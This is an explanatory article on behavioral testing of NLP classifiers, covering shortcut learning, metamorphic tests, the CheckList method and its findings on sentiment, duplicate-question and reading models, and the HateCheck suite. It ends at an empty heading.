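# Behavioral testing of NLP models with templates and with human-AI test generation

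## What a held-out score measures and what it can hide

Behavioral testing evaluates natural language processing (NLP) models, the programs that classify, translate or answer questions about human language. A tester writes or collects inputs that exercise one ability, such as handling the word "not", decides what a correct output would be, runs the model and counts the failures. The idea comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to NLP in a systematic form with CheckList, a method in which people build tests from sentence patterns. In AdaTest (2022), a language model generates test inputs and a person picks the good ones. By 2026, language models often write the tests and grade the answers as well. All of these tools supplement an older kind of evaluation, the score on held-out data, because that score can miss failures.

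### A classifier and its score

Much of the early work concerned text classifiers, which assign a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a product review, or spam or not spam for an email. A classifier computes a number for each label, then rescales the numbers to be positive and add up to one, usually by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. People read the results as probabilities. For "The room was lovely", a sentiment classifier might return 0.98 for positive and 0.02 for negative. The label with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. The rescaling does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.98 are right 98 times in 100. Researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right.

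To build a classifier, developers gather examples with known labels and split them at random into a larger training set and a smaller held-out set. Training adjusts the model to reproduce the labels in the training set. The held-out set stays out of training because a model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly.

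A held-out score is a good estimate of how often the model will be right on new text from the same source. With 10,000 held-out examples and an accuracy around 94%, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or roughly a quarter of a percentage point. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out data often lack coverage and share the biases of the training data, so the score can overstate how well a model will do in real use. A single number also doesn't show developers where the model fails.

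### Why the held-out set shares the model's shortcuts

The best-documented case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task has no sensible answer without the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres, it got 52 to 54%, against about 35%.

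The crowd workers often used "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction, and added a purpose to write a neutral sentence, as in a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the one example in the workers' instructions, which turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". The same workers wrote the held-out examples, so a model that learns the habits does well on those too. When the researchers divided the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly, the best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, compared with 86.5% on the whole set. Some of that gap would appear anyway, since an example that one classifier gets wrong is probably harder for others too, but this seems unlikely to explain all 20 points.

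A shortcut is a rule that works on the data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a toy example to show why held-out data cannot expose one. A network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and held-out pictures, the moons are smaller and the two shapes tend to appear in different places. Shape, size and position therefore all predict the category, and a network using any one of them could get a perfect held-out score. The network in the example learned to use position. Only pictures that break these patterns, such as stars where moons usually appear, can distinguish the rules.

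Real data usually contain a few such counterexamples, though perhaps too few to matter. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined the rule "if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, answer entailment". The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 contain a negation, so a different shortcut would account for them. They trained four models on MultiNLI, and all four scored well on its test set. On new sentence pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored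 0% on pairs that exchange subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not seem to fix this. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers given only the hypothesis again did far better than they should have, now on data written by language models. They also transferred better to other models' data than to SNLI, which may mean that different language models write in similar ways.

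### Errors that come with high confidence

A shortcut can make a model confident in its answer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model still treats words such as "not", "nobody" and "never" as signs of contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84. A model misled by such a shortcut may give a wrong answer a high probability.

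In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) distinguish errors a model makes with high confidence from those it makes with low confidence. They give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Color separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn color and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, because every white animal in its training pictures was a cat.

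Many systems act automatically on predictions above some confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person, so no one reviews a confident error. Choosing the least confident predictions for human labeling, a standard way to improve a model with few labels, also misses these errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that a sensible operator puts the least protection around the most confident predictions, so mistakes there do the most damage. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of accuracy but may turn up few of these errors because they are rare, as Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*.

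An invented example shows how little a failure can change the score. Suppose a sentiment classifier has a held-out set of 10,000 reviews, and 50 of them (0.5%) are negative reviews that follow the pattern "I wanted to love this blender". Because of the word "love", the model labels all 50 positive, each with a confidence of 0.97. It is right on 94% of the other 9,950 reviews, which leaves 597 ordinary errors and a held-out accuracy of 93.5%. If it had classified all 50 correctly, its accuracy would have been 94.0%. Failing completely on this pattern lowers accuracy by half a point, about as much as the score might change if the developers had drawn a different 10,000 reviews.

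Suppose the operator sends a review to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 0.80. Suppose also that there are 800 such reviews and the model got 400 of them wrong.

| Invented figures | All reviews | Reviews the system decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Errors | 647 | 247 |
| Errors on the "wanted to love" pattern | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 97.3% |

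The safeguard raises accuracy on the automatic decisions by almost four points, but it removes none of the 50 pattern errors, whose share of the mistakes rises from 8% to 20%. The pattern's 0.5% share of the examples is also specific to this held-out set. If a company runs the same model on its complaints inbox, where the pattern might make up a tenth of the messages, accuracy falls to about 85% even if everything else stays the same.

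A single confident error proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated model should be wrong on one in twenty of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence. It is more interesting to find a kind of input on which the model errs far more often than its confidence implies, as it does on the blender sentences. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors from skewed training data cluster in this way, and they build an algorithm to search for the clusters. Behavioral testing relies on much the same assumption, except that the tester guesses which kinds of input might produce a cluster and writes examples of them.

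### What software engineers do instead

Programmers have long tested software by running it on chosen inputs. In behavioral testing, also called black-box testing, the tester checks outputs against expectations without using any knowledge of the program's internals. The same tests can therefore compare NLP models with different designs and training data, including commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet.

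A unit test, the smallest common form of software test, runs one piece of a program on a fixed input with a known answer. For example, it might check that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A neural network has no separate part for negation that a tester could run alone, so the nearest equivalent is a small set of simple sentences that all depend on negation, each with its correct label.

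Someone still has to supply the correct label. Software engineers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. A sorted list is easy to check, but *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives a harder case, a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. If every link runs both ways, though, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. The tester can also pick a stop along the route and check that the program's distances for the two legs add up to the total. If the numbers disagree, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the right distance.

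This is a metamorphic test, which checks a relation between outputs instead of checking each output on its own. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) write this as R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)), where f is the program, R_i is a relation between inputs and R_o is a relation between outputs. For natural language inference, R_i might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o "the labels are equal". They found that a version of GPT-4 answered "neutral" to one wording of a question and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so they could tell that at least one answer was wrong without labeling either.

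The method can miss wrong answers because a relation can hold even when the model is wrong, and their larger experiment measures how often this happens. They ran about 560,000 such tests, covering 36 relations, on three language models from 2023 and 2024. The relation failed in 18% of the tests. In about 27%, it held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong according to the dataset's label, often because the model made the same mistake twice. About 11% of the tests exposed a fault even though the answer to the original input was right, so a label on that input alone could not have revealed it.

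A more serious problem for anyone hoping to avoid human judgment is that many of the violations are not real faults. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of them by hand, only 62% were real. A mathematical relation such as x² = (−x)² is exact, but a change to a text that should preserve its meaning sometimes destroys it. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that then changes its answer is hardly at fault. Because these false alarms come from the test, a better model would not remove them, and they would presumably make up a larger share of the failures as real faults became rarer.

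Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. They inserted negations by rule into about 200 sentences and gave them to DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier trained on movie reviews. The label flipped, as expected, only 28.5% of the time, and average confidence moved by 0.0145. Taken at face value, these results mean the classifier mostly ignored the negation. But the rule also produced "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", a sentence with no clear sentiment. Both of the negation failures they print as samples show the label flipping from negative to positive, which is the result the test expected. The 28.5% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores negation, though negation is a well-known difficulty for such models.

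A test case is valid if it has a correct expectation, either a label or a relation, and belongs to the behavior the tester means to test. A garbled sentence is a poor test of negation even if someone can label it. The failure rate, the share of a test's cases that the model gets wrong, is less informative when fewer of the cases are valid.

### Testing before 2020

NLP researchers had been writing targeted tests for decades. A challenge set, or test suite, is a collection of examples built to test particular language phenomena. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) contrasts these sets with ordinary benchmarks, which mirror how often each phenomenon occurs in natural text and so may barely test the rare ones. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) describes a Hewlett-Packard suite from as early as 1987 for testing parsers,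 programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. In the 1990s, *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, presented suites for English, French and German that included deliberately ungrammatical sentences and labeled each item with the phenomenon it tested. The sentence pairs of McCoy and colleagues are a later example.

Other researchers altered existing text automatically, adding typos, changing people's names or searching for small edits that would change a prediction. Each technique tested one kind of weakness, most often robustness to noise. Error analysis, in which a person reads a model's held-out mistakes and groups them, could find more kinds. In the invented blender case, someone who read a random 100 of the 647 errors would see about eight that fit the pattern, probably enough to notice it. If the held-out set had contained only one such review, or none, reading the errors would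 not have revealed the pattern.

Ribeiro and colleagues complain that each of these approaches covered a single task or a few abilities and gave no general guidance on what to test. Someone who had built a classifier for hotel complaints in 2019 could borrow a typo generator from one paper and a list of names from another, but most of the published challenge sets would have been no use because they tested natural language inference.

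## 2020: CheckList, its templates and what they found

Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList for people who have a model but no ready-made tests for their task and little idea where to begin. It combines a procedure for deciding what to test with open-source software for producing the test cases. The paper won the best overall paper award at ACL 2020, one of the main NLP conferences.

### Capabilities and test types

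A tester using CheckList fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, meaning abilities that the task requires, and whose columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary; taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms); robustness to typos and irrelevant changes; named entities, such as people and places; fairness; the order of events; negation; coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to); semantic roles (who did what to whom); and logic, such as giving the same answer when two questions swap places. Testers should add any others their task needs.

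The list of capabilities is the same for every task, but the correct behavior depends on the task. If a tester replaces Chicago with Dallas in a tweet about a flight, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer. If the tester replaces England with Turkey in one of two questions about a country's population, a model that detects duplicate questions should no longer label them as duplicates. Someone who knows the task has to work out what each capability requires of a model.

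CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of short, simple examples with known labels that check one behavior, like a unit test in software. One sentiment MFT contains sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary" (positive) and "I despised that aircraft" (negative). A model can label a long review correctly despite mishandling one word, because many other words usually point to the same label. This is less likely with a five-word sentence.

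An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should not change the model's output. For example, the tester takes a real tweet to an airline, replaces "San Jose" with "Denver" and runs the model on both versions.

A directional expectation test (DIR) changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive. The expectation can also be a specific label, as in the England and Turkey example. INV and DIR are metamorphic tests, so the tester can apply them to unlabeled messages from real users.

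Almost any edit shifts a model's probabilities a little, so Ribeiro and colleagues count an INV case as a failure only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. Two of the models they tested, BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, had been trained only on the labels positive and negative, so the researchers treated a positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Suppose a typo moves the positive probability from 0.65 to 0.68. The label changes from neutral to positive, but the case passes because the move is so small. A move from 0.60 to 0.75 fails. A drop from 0.99 to 0.70 passes because the label stays positive, even though the probability moves further than in the other two cases.

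In the DIR tests on added phrases, a case fails if the sentiment score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1, regardless of the label. For example, a tweet whose positive score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 after an insult is added fails, even though the model labels it negative both times. Testers can set the tolerance for a DIR test in the software, and a smaller one would produce more failures.

Using more than one type of test on the same capability can reveal failures that a single type would miss. Google's sentiment service passed every case in an MFT on named entities but failed 20.8% of cases when the researchers switched the place names in real tweets.

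### Building a test from a template

Writing hundreds of test sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList testers write templates, which are sentences with slots that the software fills from lists of words. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues turn "I didn't love the food." into "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}."

Suppose a tester writes three lists for this template. The first has four negations: "didn't", "don't", "can't say I" and "wouldn't say I". The second has five positive verbs: "love", "like", "enjoy", "appreciate" and "admire". The third has ten things, such as "food", "flight" and "service". The software generates every combination, which gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. All of them should be negative, so the tester gives the label once for the whole template.

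The tester then runs the classifier on the 200 sentences. Say it gets 60 of them wrong, a failure rate of 60 / 200 = 30%. The tester can also split the result by the words in a slot:

| Negation (invented figures) | Sentences | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| don't | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| can't say I | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| wouldn't say I | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

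None of these phrases has a 30% failure rate on its own. The same classifier would have had a failure rate of 10 / 150, or about 7%, if the tester had left out "can't say I", and 160 / 300, or about 53%, if the tester had instead added two more phrases that the classifier always gets wrong.

Adding sentences to a test does not necessarily add evidence. With 100 things in the last list, the test would have 2,000 sentences, but if the classifier treats "food" and "flight" alike, the tester learns nothing new about negation. Adding more kinds of negation does help, and Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason for using templates, since a small set of cases might include only the forms of negation that a model can handle.

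Google's service failed 76.4% of the cases in the real test with this template. Most of the tests in Ribeiro and colleagues' conference talk had 500 cases each, and those for duplicate questions had 1,000.

### Words from a language model

A template is only as varied as its lists, and it is hard to think of thirty positive verbs. CheckList therefore suggests words using a masked language model (RoBERTa for English), which is trained to guess a hidden word from the words around it. The tester blanks out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", and the model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved", "regret" and so on.

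These suggestions fit the sentence but may not suit the test. In the talk, the researchers look for positive adjectives to fill the blank in "This is a ___ book". The suggestions are "good", "great", "beautiful", "big", "nice" and "bad", so the tester has to remove "big" and "bad". The documentation for the software, *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), has a harder example. The model's replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult", and only "great" clearly keeps the sentiment.

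Suggestions don't always need filtering. For "This is a good ___", RoBERTa suggests "idea", "question", "sign", "plan" and "movie", and the sentence stays positive with any of them. The tester can also use WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, to limit suggestions to synonyms or antonyms that fit the sentence. The software also includes lists of first and last names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and words for sexual orientation, and functions that add typos or negations to existing text. According to the documentation, the lists of names come from Wikidata and so favor names that appear on Wikipedia.

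RoBERTa only suggests words to fill a gap in a sentence a person has written. The tester still chooses the capability, writes the template, decides the right answer, and sorts the suggested words. These decisions matter more when one template produces hundreds of cases. If the tester had put "recommend" in the list of positive verbs above, the software would have produced "I didn't recommend the flight", which may not be negative, since the speaker may simply not have been asked for a recommendation. Any test that used the same list would have the same fault.

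### Sentiment analysis

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them further on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. BERT classified 92.7% of held-out SST-2 sentences correctly, and RoBERTa 94.8%. All three companies listed social media as a use for their services, so the INV and DIR tests use real tweets to airlines, and most of the test sentences are about airlines.

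The table gives failure rates, in percent, for some of the tests.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT, neutral words: "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| MFT, positive or negative words: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| INV, add a random web address or user name to a tweet | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
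| DIR, add a negative phrase: "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| MFT, change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| MFT, negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| MFT, negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| MFT, negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
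| MFT, negated positive with words between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

Some of these failures are hard to excuse in a commercial product. All three services got nearly every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" wrong. Google's service also failed 15% of the cases in the simplest MFT, which included sentences like "I like this seat." Its score became noticeably more positive for about a third of the tweets when the researchers added an insult.

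BERT and RoBERTa did better than the commercial services on almost every test that did not require a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising, because the companies regularly used customer feedback to test and improve their services, while the two research models were trained on movie reviews.

BERT failed 94.6% of the neutral sentences without negation because its training data contained no neutral examples. It also failed 98.4% of the negated neutral sentences, but most of those failures probably have the same cause, so they are weak evidence of a problem with negation. In their talk, the researchers warn that a model can fail a test without lacking the capability the test is named for, because capabilities are intertwined.

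Testing the models on held-out sentences that contain negation, the usual way to check how they handle it, showed little sign of a problem. These sentences make up 18% of the SST-2 validation set. BERT got 91.5% of them right and RoBERTa 93.9%, each only about a point lower than on the full set.

BERT does well on real sentences with negation but fails 84.8% of the sentences that end in "but it wasn't". One likely reason is that other words in a review can give away the label even when the review contains "not" or "never". A model could also do well by treating negation as a sign of a bad review, if movie reviews with negation are usually bad. The MFT sentences remove this help by containing little besides the negation and the word it applies to.

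BERT is a much clearer example than RoBERTa of a model that scores high but fails simple tests. Ribeiro and colleagues write that both models fail simple negation tests, but RoBERTa failed only 2.6% of the negated negatives and 7.2% of the sentences with negation at the end. Apart from the neutral sentences, its only high failure rate on negation was 30.2%, on sentences like the one about the pilot and the Tuesday, which are not so simple.

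The fairness tests used the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", which produces sentences such as "I am a black woman." The commercial services always labeled these sentences neutral. BERT always labeled them negative when the {PROTECTED} slot contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive for terms such as "Asian" and "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the commercial services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test, not that they are fair.

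CheckList's results depend on the tester choosing the right expected labels. The paper lists "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the expected label "negative". This is almost certainly a misprint, because BERT failed only 3.6% of that test and would have failed a large part of it if the test itself contained labels like that. If a tester made the same mistake in a template, every sentence generated from it would have the wrong label.

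### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

The results on the other two tasks were similar. The task in Quora Question Pairs is to determine whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on this dataset and RoBERTa 91.3%, and both had surpassed human accuracy on published benchmarks.

Both models failed about 78% of the cases in an MFT, labeling pairs like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" as duplicates. BERT failed 98.0% and RoBERTa 34.4% of the pairs that differ only in "before" and "after", such as questions about eating before or after 10pm. When the researchers changed the name in one of two duplicate questions, so that one was about Donald Trump and the other about John Green, the models still labeled the pair as duplicates about a third of the time. These errors suggest that the models rely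 heavily on how many words the two questions share.

Guessing on a two-way choice would fail about 50% of the time, so a failure rate near 100% shows that a model is not guessing. It could still be giving the same answer every time. A model that always answered "duplicate" would fail every test that expects the opposite answer and pass the rest, so it helps to pair tests with opposite expectations. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with active and passive sentences. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are duplicates, and RoBERTa failed 98.6% of pairs like this. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are not duplicates, and it failed 100% of those. RoBERTa was therefore applying some rule that gave the wrong result nearly every time, perhaps one based on the order of the names, rather than favoring one answer.

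Another test swaps the two questions. If A duplicates B, then B duplicates A. BERT's predictions broke this rule in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. These are among the lowest failure rates the paper reports for this task, but any failure on such a basic requirement is odd.

For reading comprehension, the researchers tested a larger version of BERT that scored 93.2 on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by picking out words from a passage. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The researchers' own test passages were one or two sentences long. When a passage said there was a tiny purple box in the room and the question asked what size it was, the model answered "purple". It failed 82.4% of cases like this, every case that asked who was *not* an actor, and every case that required matching "he" and "she" to a man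 and a woman.

Another test shows how an average can hide a pattern. The passage was "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is." and the question was "Who is a {PROF}?" When the profession was "doctor" and the passage named a man first and a woman second, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the names swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. A tester who mixed men's and women's names evenly in both slots would have seen failure rates of about 46% for doctors and 32% for secretaries. The tester might then have concluded that the model was generally weak at negation, when much of the problem was that it relied on stereotypes.

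One can reasonably object that no one trained these models on passages of two short sentences, and that SQuAD contains nothing like them. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this in their talk, and say that some of the failures are by design and not surprising. They answer that training data will never cover everything people write, and that a dataset lacks short passages only because of how its makers happened to collect it. That is more convincing for sentiment than for reading comprehension, because people do write short tweets about airlines, but few need a computer to answer questions about a seven-word passage. For the reading model, the tests are better evidence that it got its high score without learning some basic skills than that its users would often see these errors.

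### What a failure rate means

Ribeiro and colleagues say their published sentiment table presents a subset of tests with high failure rates, and they describe the tables for the other two tasks as selections. Averaging the rows therefore wouldn't show that Google's service gets about half of all simple sentences wrong.

A single failure rate also does not estimate how often the model will be wrong in use. As with the invented blender reviews, the overall error rate is the sum, over all kinds of input, of each kind's share of the inputs times the model's error rate on it. A CheckList test gives a rough error rate for one kind, with the particular wordings the tester chose, but not its share. Microsoft's service failed 100% of the sentences with the negation at the end, but finding out how much that matters requires looking at the messages its customers send.

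The failure rate also depends on the template, even within one capability. Google's rates on the four negation tests in the table run from 39.6% to 100%. Another tester's sentences would have produced different rates. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point in their talk and suggest focusing less on the exact rate than on whether it is "high enough" to matter, which they say can be a subjective judgment. A tester might reasonably pass a model that fails only on rare words.

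A low failure rate is even less informative. The researchers say that passing a test only gives more confidence that the basics work, because the cases are never comprehensive. People using AdaTest in 2022 found failures in topics where models had passed CheckList's tests, and other researchers who reused the published templates found faults in them.

The failure rate in an MFT also doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A wrong label counts as a failure whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so the rate doesn't show how many of the errors a confidence threshold would catch. INV and DIR tests use probabilities, but only to measure how much the output changed. A DIR test can fail even when the model labels every input correctly.

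With the neutral band used for BERT and RoBERTa, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" passes if the model returns positive or neutral, so it fails only if the probability of positive is at or below 1/3. All of BERT's failures on this test therefore had a probability of at least 2/3 for negative, which rules out near-ties. The paper gives no confidence figures for the failures, so it is unclear how many of these errors would have passed a threshold of 0.9.

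CheckList lets testers write custom expectations that use the model's probabilities. The documentation includes one that passes a case only if the model's highest probability is above 0.95. To count only the confident errors that nobody reviews, a tester could adapt it to fail a case only when the label is wrong and the probability is above the threshold at which the system acts alone.

### Two studies with users

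Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies to test whether other people could use the method. In one, they approached the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. This was a demanding case because the team already tested its model on public datasets and on its own benchmarks for things like negation and emojis, and added new examples after fixing bugs that customers reported.

The session lasted about five hours. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the tests they had already written, and the team proposed about 30 tests covering all the capabilities. Half were MFTs, and the rest were split roughly equally between INV and DIR. With the researchers' help, the team had time to implement about 20. The team thought of several things the researchers had not, such as feelings expressed in hashtags like "#IHateYou", implied negation as in "I wish it was good", and complaints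 that depend on what a customer expects, like "There was no AC".

The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version of the model. Its members said they had tested some capabilities for the first time and others, including negation, much more thoroughly than before. This is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much the method contributed. The paper does not count the bugs, there was no comparison group, and CheckList's inventors were in the room writing the code. Five hours of concentrated testing with outside help might have found new bugs with any method.

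The other study had a comparison group. The researchers recruited 18 people with at least a graduate course's worth of NLP experience, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, and gave each two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. Only one had worked with the dataset before. Six people received no further guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the software for templates and word suggestions. Because time was short, everyone wrote only MFTs.

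After testing, the participants rated how serious each failure was, from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production). The table counts a test as a serious bug if its author rated the failure 3 (worth investigating and fixing) or higher.

| Average per person | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
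| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of what to test seems to account for most of the increase in serious bugs found. The number found per person rose by 3.3 with the list and by a further 0.7 with the templates, even though the templates multiplied the number of cases per test by 40. The list also takes almost no effort to provide, since it is only a few short descriptions.

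The paper gives a spread of 1.2 bugs for the group without guidance, 1.7 for the group with the list, and 0.9 for the group with templates. If these are standard deviations, the difference of 3.3 bugs between the first two groups is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference of 0.7 between the last two groups is smaller than its standard error of about 0.8, so the true effect could be zero or twice that size.

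Groups that tested more capabilities also found more bugs, roughly in proportion. Dividing the average number of serious bugs by the average number of capabilities tested gives 0.69, 0.73 and 0.79 for the three groups. People without guidance tested vocabulary, taxonomy, robustness and, in a few cases, semantic roles, while the other two groups covered all the capabilities. It seems that people without guidance did not think to test whether a model can tell "before" from "after", and that the bug was easy to find once people did.

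That ease is partly specific to this model. If a model fails a share f of the possible cases for some behavior, someone who tries n independent cases will see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. BERT failed 78.4% of the tests on modifiers like "accredited", so a person with five cases would almost certainly notice. It failed only 18.6% of the cases in the simplest negation test, so a person with five cases would have about a 64% chance of seeing a failure. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues report that people in the two groups without templates often missed bugs, for example in negation, because their cases lacked variety, even when they were testing the right concept.

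Templates would probably matter more with a better model. If a model fails 2% of cases, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure with five cases and about a 98% chance with 198. Sentences from one template resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller, but it would still be large. The study compared the two kinds of help on a model that failed many basic tests almost every time, which is when extra cases add least.

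The study also had no group with templates but no list, so it can show what templates add for someone who already knows what to test, but not how much they would help on their own. It doesn't cover INV and DIR tests, where the software automates more of the process by editing real text.

The count of serious bugs depends on the participants' own ratings, and reading a list of important capabilities might have led some of them to rate failures more severely. To check, the researchers asked one new person, who had written none of the tests, to rate the bugs again, and the overall results were nearly identical. But the study counted every test with a high rating as a serious bug, so two tests for the same weakness could count as two bugs. The groups with guidance wrote more tests, which may have raised their totals somewhat.

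Together, the 12 people with the capability list wrote tests equivalent to almost all of the researchers' published MFTs for duplicate questions, along with some that the researchers had not considered. They did this in two hours, and most had no experience with the task. In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that different people tested the same capability of the same model with different cases, and propose that NLP researchers build shared test suites for each task.

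## 2021 to 2023: template tests in other hands

*HateCheck* (2020) is a shared test suite for hate speech models, of the kind that Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,728 short English texts for testing any model that sorts posts into hateful and non-hateful. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as Muslims or disabled people, or at someone for belonging to one.

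### Choosing and checking tests for hate speech

Röttger and colleagues based their tests on existing problems rather than on a general list of abilities like CheckList's. They collected known errors from earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems penalize counter speech (posts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it), so the suite includes tests for that.

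The researchers drew 59 candidate behaviors from the reading and the interviews and kept 29. They dropped anything that depends on an image, another language or the surrounding conversation. They also dropped anything without broad agreement on the right label, which ruled out humor. The suite therefore covers only clear cases and leaves out a moderator's hardest decisions.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and the other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it. The researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". About nine in ten cases come from templates with a slot for a slur or one of seven protected groups.

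A CheckList tester can label a whole template at once. In this study, five annotators read every generated sentence, for a total of nearly 20,000 readings. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the remaining 22 cases and all others from the same templates, so that each group would still have the same number of cases.

### What the held-out score missed

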